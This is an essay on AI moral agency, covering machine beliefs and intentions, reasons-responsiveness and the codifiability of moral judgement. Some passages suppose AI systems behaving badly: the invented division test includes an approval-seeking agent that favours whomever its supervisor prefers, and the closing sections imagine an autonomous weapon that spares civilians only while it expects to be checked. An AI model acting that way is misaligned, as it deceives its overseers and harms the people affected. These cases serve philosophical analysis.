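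Functionalists identify a belief by its causal role. Evidence produces it, and it leads to other beliefs and, together with desires, to action. On this view, the robot has the belief if the relevant state arises from evidence about the lift, leads the robot to infer that the lift can't carry visitors either, and disappears when the robot sees the lift moving. Some accounts similarly define wanting to deliver the medicine as being disposed to deliver it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that other accounts define desire partly by a disposition to feel pleasure, and only those require a capacity for feeling.

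An intention has a more demanding role than a desire because it settles what to do. If the robot intends to take the ramp, it stops comparing routes, works out the turns, checks that the detour won't make it late for its next delivery, and corrects itself when it misses a turn. A robot that recalculated the best next movement every second might follow the same path without intending to take the ramp.

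Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems routinely have intentional states on both interpretive and representational accounts. One example, from John Heil, is a laptop that wants to print a document and discovers that the printer is out of paper. This description may be literally true. But if beliefs and desires require so little, having them brings a machine only slightly closer to moral agency.

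### Borrowed meaning

A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people made the thermometer to measure temperature and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet uses this example to explain derived intentionality, which is aboutness that comes from outside. When a person looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it, the thought has intrinsic intentionality, because its meaning doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. The main objection to machine beliefs is that a computer, like a thermometer, has only derived intentionality. John Searle gave this objection its best-known form when he argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules can't by itself produce understanding.

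Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, uses an account of action with five conditions to assess whether computers can be moral agents. The agent has mental states, including an "intending to act"; its body does something; the mental states cause and direct this movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the first, because their internal states are not mental states and so do not include an intending to act.

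Johnson illustrates what an intending adds with the example of John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Each thinks she is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her and has a gun at hand. Only John forms the intention and shoots, and Johnson attributes this to his freedom. Some people reply that neural networks can be non-deterministic too, but she answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are so in the same morally relevant, and admittedly mysterious, way as humans.

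Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents, but if we have no way of knowing, we should suspend judgement. The example doesn't require mysterious freedom either. John may have a worse temper than Jack, or less fear of prison, and either difference would explain why only John went on to form the intention.

Johnson also argues that, although computers have a kind of intentionality because their designers set them up to respond in particular ways, it always works together with the intentionality of their designers and users. For example, a landmine may kill a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns to do so more efficiently. Its makers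 may no longer know how it works, but it learns as they programmed it to learn, so in her view it never acts alone.

This is a good reason not to let designers disown what their programs do, but it doesn't show that the program isn't also an agent. A soldier still acts in war, even though the sergeant who trained him and the minister who sent him may both have to answer for what he does there. If the program differs from the soldier, it must be because it has no intentions of its own. Johnson assumes this in the three-part picture but doesn't establish it.

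Johnson took her conditions from earlier work with Thomas Powers, who has since come to a different conclusion. Gudmunsen reports that Powers thinks computers can have intentional states because they operate on representations, and that these states can be internal to the machine, not just descriptions that suit an observer. Such states can serve as the machine's own reasons for acting. The fact that people wrote the program isn't a decisive objection. A pupil's beliefs become her own even if they came from her teachers, and she may eventually use them to argue with those teachers.

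The comparison with thermometers is also less persuasive because a thermometer makes no use of its own reading. The hospital robot uses its record of the broken lift to choose a route, revise its schedule and decide when to try again, and would do so even if no human ever looked at the record. Its designers may explain how it came to have that record, but they don't have to interpret the record for it to guide the robot.

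### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet argues against moral responsibility in systems built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
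4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the demand for commitments by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver is open to blame. The comparison seems right about blame, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could act on its own reasons without being blameworthy, so Powers needn't reject it. Functionalists can accept it too, since they will say that being committed to a promise consists in keeping it despite temptation, recognising when one has failed and trying to put things right.

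The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is harder to assess, because Keshet explains it as the state being meaningful for the subject. Powers could agree, since he too thinks that being meaningful to an observer is not enough. But if "meaningful for the subject" means that the subject itself uses the state to guide what it does, the hospital robot seems to meet the requirement. If it means that the subject must experience the state as meaningful, the premise requires consciousness, and Keshet needs an argument for that.

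On free will, Keshet is closer to the functionalists than to Johnson. He thinks freedom consists in acting for reasons and in owning and controlling one's actions, and doesn't depend on indeterminism. If so, a deterministic program doesn't by itself prevent a machine from being free.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about transformers. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and then a procedure picks one, often partly at random. Keshet says that this randomness makes the output vary but doesn't make the system the author of it. He is right that a random draw isn't a choice. A woman who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants doesn't choose by tossing it, but she did choose when she narrowed the town's restaurants down to those two. A model's probabilities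 likewise come from a great deal of computation before the draw, and some systems skip the draw and always take the most probable token. So even if sampling isn't choosing, something earlier in the process might be.

Keshet doubts this because, he argues, training teaches a model statistical regularities in language, not truth or meaning. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. This describes only the first stage of training. Developers usually then train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which they score answers the model has sampled and adjust the model accordingly.

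The goal of training doesn't tell us what internal states training produces. List quotes Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a language model may well have beliefs because beliefs could help it predict text. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced animals with beliefs about where to find water. Semler gives a good reason not to assume that this happened in language models. A separate tube would be the safest way to get food to the stomach, but humans evolved a throat shared with the airway, so people choke. Similarly, if shortcuts and memorisation are enough to predict the next word, training may never produce anything better. We have to examine the trained model to find out whether it has beliefs or only shortcuts and memorised text.

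Keshet answers functionalists by saying that a system could match our inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about how internal states cause one another, so they don't have to attribute beliefs to a lookup table whose inputs and outputs match ours.

His example about promises is a bigger problem for the machines. In one conversation a model says that people ought to keep their promises, and in another it justifies breaking them, without treating either statement as binding or trying to reconcile the two. A person who talked like this would not be very committed to keeping promises. But the example is evidence about how stable a model's states are, and stability can vary between transformers, so it doesn't support a conclusion about all of them.

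### Why Semler found no mental states

In January 2025, Semler concluded that existing AI systems had no mental states on either an interpretive or a representational account. Her examples were chatbots of the GPT-4 generation and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

She argues that ascribing beliefs to a chatbot doesn't explain its behaviour well because the supposed beliefs don't last. Rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same, and users can talk the chatbot out of its safety rules. She borrows an example from Murray Shanahan and colleagues about the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers with it in mind. A chatbot's answers fit together, but if the user has it regenerate its last reply, it names a different object, so it never had one in mind.

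Semler argues mainly against *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one stable goal might lie behind the varied behaviour. Semler finds the first suggestion implausible, and points out that the stance stops being useful if we need a new set of beliefs for every conversation. She answers the second by comparing chatbots to the actor Lupita Nyong'o, who also behaves differently in every role. We know from Nyong'o's interviews that there is a stable person behind the roles, but we have no such independent evidence for a chatbot.

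Semler also relies on experiments by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They had language models decode messages in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the models did better when the answer was a common phrase. The models were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is rarer in online text. We can predict both results from the design stance, because developers built these systems to predict probable text, but not from anything about the models' beliefs.

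But the design of a mind can explain its errors without showing that it has no beliefs. The moon looks larger near the horizon because of how human vision works, yet the people who see it that way still have beliefs. Semler answers that human errors and inconsistencies are exceptions among mostly consistent beliefs, and that chatbots had yet to show such consistency. That is a fair demand, but it makes her conclusion depend on how consistent the systems were at the time.

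AlphaZero is a harder case for Semler, because Dennett thought it obvious that we should treat chess computers as rational agents who want to win. She replies that calling AlphaZero's behavior knowledge of the rules adds little to saying that illegal moves earned it low rewards. If a rule of chess changed after its training, AlphaZero would keep breaking the new rule however often it lost, whereas a human player would learn. This shows that AlphaZero can't update its beliefs, but it doesn't obviously show that it has none. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to retain a new rule and still believe many things about chess. A chatbot is more like him than AlphaZero is, since it can pick up a new rule from its prompt and lose it when the conversation ends.

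On representation, Semler starts with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to impersonate one of them. When the other needs to make a weapon from the materials at hand, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or mud. David Chalmers argues that a being without senses could still think about the world through language. Semler replies that this shows a thinker needn't have senses, but doesn't show that a system trained to predict words is a thinker. Her reply is sound, but the octopus is a weaker illustration now that language models give workable advice on practical problems like this.

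Semler also looks for the kind of reasoning people ordinarily do with their beliefs. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, GPT-4 judged whether an altered object was still a mop much as people do. The study covered only mops, pencils and whistles, and Semler thinks this is far too little to show that the model understands how the world works. As counterevidence, she cites failures such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

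Semler thought machines might eventually have mental states. She expected genuine artificial agents to need a connection to the world beyond language and the ability to keep learning after release, and she noted that models of the time struggled to use tools. By July 2026, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar described agents that recall information across long interactions and pursue complex tasks over extended periods with some self-direction. On an interpretive account, these abilities are direct evidence of beliefs, because there is more behaviour to explain by taking the intentional stance. On a representational account, they are only indirect evidence, and we need to know what is going on inside the system.

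### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a neural network. In an early example that List cites, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of space and time in language models. Researchers in such studies give a model the names of many cities, record the network activity each name produces, and test whether they can work out the cities' locations from that activity alone. Gurnee and Tegmark were able to do this. They also found that the representations held up when the prompts varied and that some individual neurons reliably encoded coordinates. These findings are evidence against the idea that everything in a model changes with the wording of the question.

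Finding activity in a model that encodes the location of Paris doesn't yet show that the model believes anything about where Paris is. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs about how old it is. We would also need evidence that the model uses the information. If researchers altered that activity and the model's answers about distances, train journeys and neighbouring cities changed to match, the altered state would be doing much of what a belief about Paris does.

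Howells-Whitaker and Lazar survey recent work, much of it published after Semler's thesis. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed conditions that a model's representations must meet to count as belief-like, then, in 2026, set out a way to ascribe beliefs and desires from interpretability findings. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded that the preferences of language models already form coherent value systems. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2026) argue that findings about models' internals are incompatible with the view that these systems merely imitate linguistic patterns. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge just as many critical responses but leave them aside because their own argument doesn't depend on the outcome of the debate.

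Behavioural evidence has improved too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a single belief state can account for a model's different outputs. The researchers infer the state from the model's behaviour, then check whether it also predicts what the model does in new subject areas and when they frame a decision differently. They conclude that ascribing beliefs to language models can be a useful abstraction. Semler's objection on the interpretive account was that such ascriptions weren't useful enough, so this kind of evidence should change her mind about the models that pass.

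The case for beliefs is stronger than the case for intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves warned that a model could represent the world but behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs and desires. Even a model that represents the world accurately and has consistent preferences might not have intentions, because it might never settle on a course of action and keep to it, as the hospital robot does if it really intends to take the ramp.

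A language model by itself is a poor candidate for intentions of this kind, since it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. An agent that combines a model with stored memories and plans is a better candidate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar look to such systems for the continuity they think a person needs, though they doubt that today's systems have enough of it. Whether a stored plan amounts to an intention depends on whether the agent treats it as settled, organises its other activities around it and returns to it after an interruption. Storing the plan in a file isn't enough, just as writing "see dentist" in a diary isn't enough for a person to intend to go. If rewording the request slightly makes the agent drop the plan, it probably never had the intention.

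## Moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons

T. M. Scanlon defines a reason for an act as a consideration that counts in favour of it, and a moral reason is one that counts morally. An agent can respond well to reasons without considering any moral ones, as when it deliberates only about how to win at chess. A careful burglar can do the same. She skips the house with the barking dog, waits until the owners have left for work and takes the jewellery instead of the piano, and she would have planned differently if any of these facts had been different.

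The same fact can be a moral reason for one agent and not for another. If a burglar hears an old man coughing upstairs, she may leave because he could call the police, while someone else would leave to avoid frightening him. Gudmunsen similarly distinguishes helping someone out of concern from helping them because they are annoying and you want them to stop asking. Gudmunsen counts a reason as moral if it plays a role in some plausible moral theory, so we don't have to agree first on which theory is true. Gudmunsen admits having no fully satisfying way to decide which theories are plausible, but thinks ordinary intuition can rule out a theory that settles every question by tossing a coin.

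### What it takes to have moral concepts

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent needs moral concepts. These include wrongness and the concepts people use in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality. One of her reasons, given in her thesis, is that it would be unfair to hold an agent to moral standards it lacked the concepts to understand. She doesn't require the agent to have a correct moral theory.

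For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than getting a few cases right. We could train a parrot to say "unfair" whenever one child gets more biscuits than another, but it wouldn't have the concept of unfairness. A stricter test is the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, someone with the concept of unfairness can wonder whether a tax is unfair, or whether a kind act might be unfair to the people who miss out, whereas the parrot can't use the word beyond the case it was trained on.

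A system that is good at producing sentences may easily produce new combinations of words, so we should also check whether it draws the right conclusions from them. For candidates without language, Semler points to tests by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, which check whether the candidate can recognise objects and properties again, whether it behaves in ways that the immediate stimulus doesn't dictate, and whether it connects one concept with another.

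Semler thinks that having moral concepts also requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. Breaking a promise violates a moral norm, whereas shaking hands with the left hand violates only a convention. Psychologists test this ability in children by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority changed the rule. Children tend to say that calling out in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. To answer such questions, a child has to know which rules depend on the teacher's authority, not just which label to attach to each act.

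Semler imagines a chatbot that can sort norms into these two groups when asked, but doesn't detect the same features when they arise in conversation. She says it would have moral concepts without being sensitive to moral considerations. One could object that it only partly grasps the concepts, since people who know what a promise is usually notice when they are about to break one.

People, too, can understand moral concepts without responding to moral reasons, or respond to moral reasons while misapplying moral concepts. Semler's example of the first is the psychopath, who knows that certain acts are morally wrong but doesn't see this as a reason to avoid them. Huckleberry Finn is an example of the second. He believes it would be right to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels drawn to help Jim, and does. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the features that make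 helping Jim right, even though he would call it wrong.

Gudmunsen goes further and thinks a person who can't speak could respond to moral reasons purely through sympathy, or through a refined habit of copying others, without any conceptual understanding of those reasons. Huck's case offers little support for this, because he has plenty of moral concepts and misapplies one of them. But it does suggest that an agent can act on a moral consideration without classifying it as moral.

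### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

The best-known account of responsiveness is in Fischer and Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book they first published in 1998. They ask how much control over an act a person needs to be morally responsible for it. They distinguish receptivity, which means recognising reasons, from reactivity, which means choosing in accordance with them.

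Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote the full definition. Fischer and Ravizza consider the kind of process that actually led to the act, which they call the mechanism. They then ask what the agent would do in other situations if the same kind of mechanism were at work. The mechanism is "moderately responsive" to reasons if

- the agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who understands the agent's values and beliefs;
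- the agent would react to at least one sufficient reason to act differently, in at least one possible scenario.

Coates and Swenson use an example adapted from Fischer and Ravizza to explain why recognition of reasons must follow a pattern. Eric sees that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he wouldn't see a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy one, he doesn't seem to grasp why $1,000 is a reason. Responding to more reasons doesn't help if they are all bizarre. McKenna imagines that whether Edwina helps Edward depends only on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic, but this is no saner than if it depended only on the cap.

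An outsider has to be able to understand the pattern in how an agent weighs reasons, but doesn't have to agree with it. Someone who always puts her family first weighs reasons differently from someone who treats everyone alike, and an outsider can understand both. Some patterns are more intelligible than others, and Coates and Swenson use this difference to explain why we blame young adolescents less than adults.

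Because some of the reasons must be moral, a chess program fails this test however well it plays. The burglar probably passes because, like most adults, she can recognise that the owners' loss counts against robbing them, even though she doesn't let this stop her. Gudmunsen similarly points out that someone who can respond to moral reasons but refuses to is still a moral agent.

### Why recognition has to meet a higher standard

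Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise a whole pattern of reasons, but to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. They reject a stronger condition, under which the agent would have to act on every sufficient reason, because it would excuse too many people. In an example from Coates and Swenson, Thomas has promised to pick up a friend at the airport. He knows he ought to go, but stays at home to watch a favourite film. If responsibility required him to act on every sufficient reason he recognised, his failure to do so would excuse him, and the same would be true of anyone who knowingly does wrong. Someone who could not see that a promise gave him a reason to go would have a much better excuse.

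Fischer and Ravizza also think that reacting to reasons is a general ability. They argue that if a person's way of deciding can react to one sufficient reason to act differently, it can react to any such reason. Eric's case shows that recognising reasons isn't general in this way, so recognising one reason is only weak evidence that someone can recognise others.

Marcia, another of Coates and Swenson's characters, breaks the same promise because depression makes it hard for her to get off the couch. She would get up if someone credible offered her $1 million to leave her apartment for an hour, or if the building caught fire. This is enough to make her reactive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, so she can be partly responsible for leaving her friend at the airport.

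Critics think that reacting in one scenario is not enough. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses an objection by Alfred Mele, whose best-known example is a man with such severe agoraphobia that he misses his daughter's wedding next door. He would go outside only if his house were on fire. It seems wrong to infer that he could have gone to the wedding. Coates and Swenson report that McKenna would require reactions in more than one scenario, though not in as broad a pattern as for recognition. They propose that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how different circumstances would have to be for the agent to react. It would take a fortune or a fire to move Marcia, but presumably much less to move Thomas, so he is more to blame.

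The idea that reacting to reasons is a general ability is even less secure for machines. A person who can leave the house for money can usually leave it for a friend, because they move and decide in much the same way in both cases. But a payment system might have a routine that cancels a transfer when it detects fraud and no way to cancel one because someone else has a better claim to the money. To find out whether a machine can react to moral reasons, we need to see it react to several kinds of moral reasons.

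### Why they assess the mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fischer and Ravizza among the philosophers who deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt popularized this view with a kind of example that also explains why Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism behind an act. Suppose Nora finds a wallet. Unknown to her, a surgeon has put a device in her brain that will make her keep the wallet if she is about to decide to hand it in. She decides to keep it because she wants the money, so the device never does anything. Nora couldn't have handed the wallet in, but she still seems blameworthy for keeping it.

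On Fischer and Ravizza's account, whether Nora was responsive to reasons depends on the ordinary deliberation that actually led her to keep the wallet. That deliberation was responsive if, without the device, it would have led her to return the wallet for a good enough reason. If we asked only what Nora would have done in other circumstances, she would seem unresponsive, because the device would have made her keep the wallet however strong the case for returning it. Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism that produces an action, here Nora's deliberation, to be the agent's own, which matters when someone else has designed the agent's values.

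The same approach works for a machine with a separate safety filter. If the filter blocks every payment above £500, and the machine decides to pay someone £400 after considering her claim, the filter played no part in the decision. If the machine was going to pay £900 and the filter stopped it, the blocked payment isn't evidence either way about whether the machine responds to reasons.

It is sometimes hard to say what belongs to the mechanism. Coates and Swenson count Marcia's depression as part of her mechanism. When an operator instructs a language model to treat everyone fairly, we could count the instruction as part of the mechanism or as a fact the mechanism responds to. A model that divides money fairly only when given this instruction would pass the test if the instruction is part of the mechanism, but might fail if it isn't.

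### Semler's three parts

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and illustrates the difference between the first two with the example of Aleks, who is choosing between two paths home. Taking the quicker path would injure a bystander, while the longer one would hurt nobody.

- Sensitivity: Aleks notices that the injury is morally relevant.
- Recognition: he counts it as a reason against taking the quick path.
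- Control: he can change his decision accordingly, and would decide differently if the reasons were different.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone may know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading faces, and so fail to notice when he is hurting someone. A psychopath may notice the pain but not count it as a reason against the act. Semler also suggests that an AI system might recognise a moral reason but be unable to overcome its training goals, much as a person with a severe addiction may be unable to resist an urge.

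Noticing the right things by accident isn't enough for moral sensitivity. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into objects will also avoid bumping into people, but it treats a foot and a chair leg alike. Self-driving cars are more discriminating because their designers gave human safety special weight, but they don't detect injustice or violations of rights. Semler thinks a morally sensitive system would have to notice moral considerations reliably, whatever its task. If a user asked it for code to break into a website, for instance, it should notice the user's purpose as well as the programming problem.

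Semler's first two abilities roughly correspond to Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity, and the third to their reactivity. She calls the third "regulative control", which is confusing because Fischer and Ravizza use that phrase for the freedom to do otherwise. Her division helps locate a fault in a machine, which might lie in its sensors, in how it weighs considerations or in how it turns a judgement into an act. Fischer and Ravizza say more about what the agent's responses should look like across many cases.

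### Dividing £1,000

Machines increasingly decide who gets what. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) counts such decisions among the morally important ones that people will hand over to machines. Semler briefly mentions an agent who must divide money between two people and would decide differently if one had stolen from the other. The version of this case below is invented, including all the numbers.

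An agent has £1,000 to divide between Amira and Ben. To begin with, there is no relevant difference between them, and each gets £500. We then change one fact at a time, returning to the original situation before each change.

- Need: Ben needs £700 for overdue rent or he will lose his flat, while Amira has no urgent bills.
- Desert: the money is payment for a job, and Amira did 60 per cent of the work.
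- Past theft: Ben has stolen £200 from Amira and still has it.
- Irrelevant detail: Ben is wearing a baseball cap.

Reasonable amounts for Amira are £300, £600, £700 and £500. In the theft case, the agent moves £200 from Ben's half to Amira's. She gets £700 but has lost £200, and he gets £300 but has kept £200, so each ends up £500 better off overall. Other answers are defensible. For example, someone might think Amira shouldn't have to cover all of Ben's rent.

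The table shows what Amira would get from four imaginary agents, with three further changes to help tell them apart.

| What changes | Full | Partial | Surface | Approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £500 | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Ben needs £700 for rent | £300 | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Amira did 60 per cent of the work | £600 | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| Ben stole £200 from her | £700 | £500 | £700 | £700 |
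| Ben is wearing a baseball cap | £500 | £500 | £550 | £500 |
| Ben stole only £50 from her | £550 | £500 | £700 | £550 |
| Ben stole £200 but has paid it back | £500 | £500 | £700 | £500 |
| The agent's supervisor favours Ben | £500 | £500 | £500 | £300 |

The partial agent and the surface agent each get one of the first four changes wrong, so a simple score would rate them equally. But the partial agent's answers make sense. It responds to need and work and ignores past wrongs between the two people, as some humans might. The surface agent only appeared to respond to the theft. It reacts to the word "stole" regardless of how much Ben took or whether he has returned it. This is the same kind of mistake Eric makes when he sees a reason at one price and not at the next. The cap also affects the surface agent, perhaps because people in caps happened to get less in the examples it learned from.

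The approval-seeking agent is harder to detect, since it gives the same answers as the full agent until its supervisor wants something different. Semler describes a man who avoids telling a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason isn't a moral one, and we would find this out if he were in a room full of men who liked such jokes.

A fifth agent might give each person £500 every time. It might not recognise any of the differences, or it could have promised equal shares and think promises come first. This is why Fischer and Ravizza's outsider needs to know the agent's values. If Ben would die without £700 of medicine, an agent that cares about promises might make an exception, or at least see a case for one. A program that can only divide by two would do neither.

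We can also change two facts together. If Ben needs £700 for rent and has stolen £200, his need favours giving Amira £300 and the theft favours giving her £700. There may be no single right answer between these figures. But if we increase the amount he stole and change nothing else, an agent that takes the theft seriously shouldn't give Ben more. If we swap the names throughout the story, the agent should swap the shares.

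These tests measure recognition more than reaction. To test reaction, we would have to let the agent transfer the money. If it says that Amira should get £700 and then sends her £500, it has recognised the reason but failed to act on it. Even an agent that got everything right would show only that it can divide money fairly. Gudmunsen thinks a moral agent must respond to moral reasons as a general class, and proposes that the least controversial standard is to do so about as well as typical humans do. An agent that divided money perfectly but had no objection to cruelty would fall well short of that standard.

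### If nobody can write morality down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that machines can exercise moral judgement. They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, sets out their first objection as follows:

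1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Morality is codifiable, in the definition that Gudmunsen quotes from Purves and colleagues, if universal rules could capture the true moral theory and a morally uneducated person could competently apply them in any situation. John McDowell argued that this is implausible because, however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy holds that general principles aren't part of moral judgement at all.

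Suppose we tell a machine to give more money to the person who needs it more. That works when Ben needs £700 for rent, but not when he needs it to pay someone to beat Amira up. We could add an exception for people who want to harm someone. But Ben might need the money for a lawyer to sue Amira. That would leave her worse off too, but she might deserve it. We might never finish adding exceptions.

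Danaher finds the second premise plausible but isn't convinced of it. He thinks the first premise overlooks machine learning. A programmer can write a procedure that lets the machine find its own moral principles from many examples, instead of writing the principles directly. Similarly, programs that learn from photographs recognise faces well, though nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face.

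Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that what a computer does must be "either arbitrary or strictly rulelike". In one sense this is true of a trained neural network, because it carries out fixed arithmetic on its inputs. But the rules of that arithmetic aren't about need or theft. If they don't count as a moral code, then the first premise is false, because a machine could exercise moral judgement without one. If they do count, then the second premise means that no calculation could reproduce moral judgement, which is more than McDowell's point about mechanical rules establishes. That premise, read this way, would also rule out reproducing a person's moral judgement by simulating her brain, and Danaher thinks we should leave that possibility open.

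Children learn to make moral judgements about new situations from a limited number of examples, so there must be something to learn, even if nobody can state it. This answers a possible defence of the objection, that what matters morally varies so much from case to case that there is no pattern for a machine to learn.

Learning doesn't always remove the need for human judgement, however. Semler describes MedEthEx, a system that learned to resolve dilemmas in medical ethics from cases that an ethicist supplied. For each possible action, the ethicist estimated how strongly it involved the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. MedEthEx then learned how to balance the three. Nobody had written a principle for it to follow, but the ethicist had already done the part that is hardest to codify, judging how much was at stake in a patient's situation. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*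 surveys top-down systems, which follow principles, and bottom-up systems, which learn, and proposes combining the two to decide who should receive a kidney.

### A machine that copies people

Gudmunsen accepts the second premise for the sake of argument and answers with an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. Its designers have collected records of human moral decisions over hundreds of years, together with the facts of each situation. To make a decision, the machine finds a past situation that is the same in all relevant respects and does what the human did. Nobody has given it any moral principles, but Gudmunsen thinks it responds to moral reasons about as well as people do.

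One objection is that the machine would be inconsistent. In Gudmunsen's example, it is negotiating with a hostage-taker and begins by copying a very cautious negotiator. When this fails, the situation no longer matches the first record, so the machine switches to copying an aggressive negotiator who wants to storm the building. Gudmunsen replies that this would be erratic but not incompetent, since most negotiators respond to similar reasons. Responding to similar reasons may be enough to produce acceptable decisions, but the inconsistency is a problem on Fischer and Ravizza's account. They ask whether an agent's pattern of responses makes sense to someone who understands its values, and a machine that borrows a different person's values at each step may have no values of its own.

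The machine also has to identify which past situations are relevantly the same. No two situations are exactly alike, so Gudmunsen allows it a margin of error for irrelevant differences. In the division case, it would have to ignore Ben's baseball cap and take into account that he had paid back the money. But telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones is a large part of what Purves and colleagues think nobody can reduce to rules. Perhaps the machine could learn to do this from examples, but then the learning would answer their objection, and the enormous archive would matter much less.

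Gudmunsen doesn't think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it depends entirely on other people's judgement and so can't be responsible for what it does. But he does think it acts for the same reasons as the people it copies, since it responds to the same facts. That is doubtful, because the burglar and the considerate visitor both respond to the old man's cough but leave for different reasons.

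### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection is that a machine could do what morality requires but not for the right reasons. This objection doesn't depend on whether morality can be codified. To test how much it matters, Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions, imagines a choice between a human soldier and an autonomous weapon. The soldier has sound moral judgement, but he is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The weapon can't use moral reasons at all, but it selects the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier when that would mean many more wrongful deaths.

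Purves and colleagues accept some of this. They think the lack of right reasons counts against using such weapons, but that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier, whom many people would be uneasy about sending to war even if he obeyed all the rules. This comparison gives us a reason to care about motives, but it doesn't show that a machine can't have the right ones.

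Purves and colleagues argue that machines can't act for reasons because doing so takes attitudes they can't have, such as beliefs about what counts in favour of an act. This argument depends on whether machines can have intentional states, not on whether morality can be codified. Semler argues that an agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps the stranger because of that belief and desire. Others think that the agent must also feel the pull of the reason, which would require consciousness.

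Semler agrees with Purves and colleagues about the chatbots of 2024, though not about machines in principle. She argues that because human raters had scored their answers during training, these chatbots were tracking what people prefer, not what is right. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbots would have given them. But someone who avoids sexist remarks might have grown up sexist if his parents had praised him for making them, and we don't conclude that he avoids them only to please his parents. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the mechanism fixed and changes the reasons, but different training would produce a different mechanism. On their approach, we should test the trained chatbot in cases where the people judging it want something wrong.

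Semler replies that children who learn from praise and scolding later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that this kind of training could give a chatbot the same ability. Whether it can is partly an empirical question, and the answer matters for Danaher's comparison. If an autonomous weapon spares civilians only because its evaluators penalise it for killing them, its error rate of 5 per cent may hold only as long as it predicts that someone will check.

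## Moral understanding and relying on another's judgement

Omar works in a care home and owns a perfect moral rulebook. It has an entry for every situation he will ever meet, worded so plainly that he can find the right entry without using moral judgement. When a letter arrives for Mrs Hall, he looks up the entry on other people's letters and delivers hers unopened. He wants to do what is right and never does anything wrong. But if someone asks him why he shouldn't read Mrs Hall's letters, he can only cite the entry.

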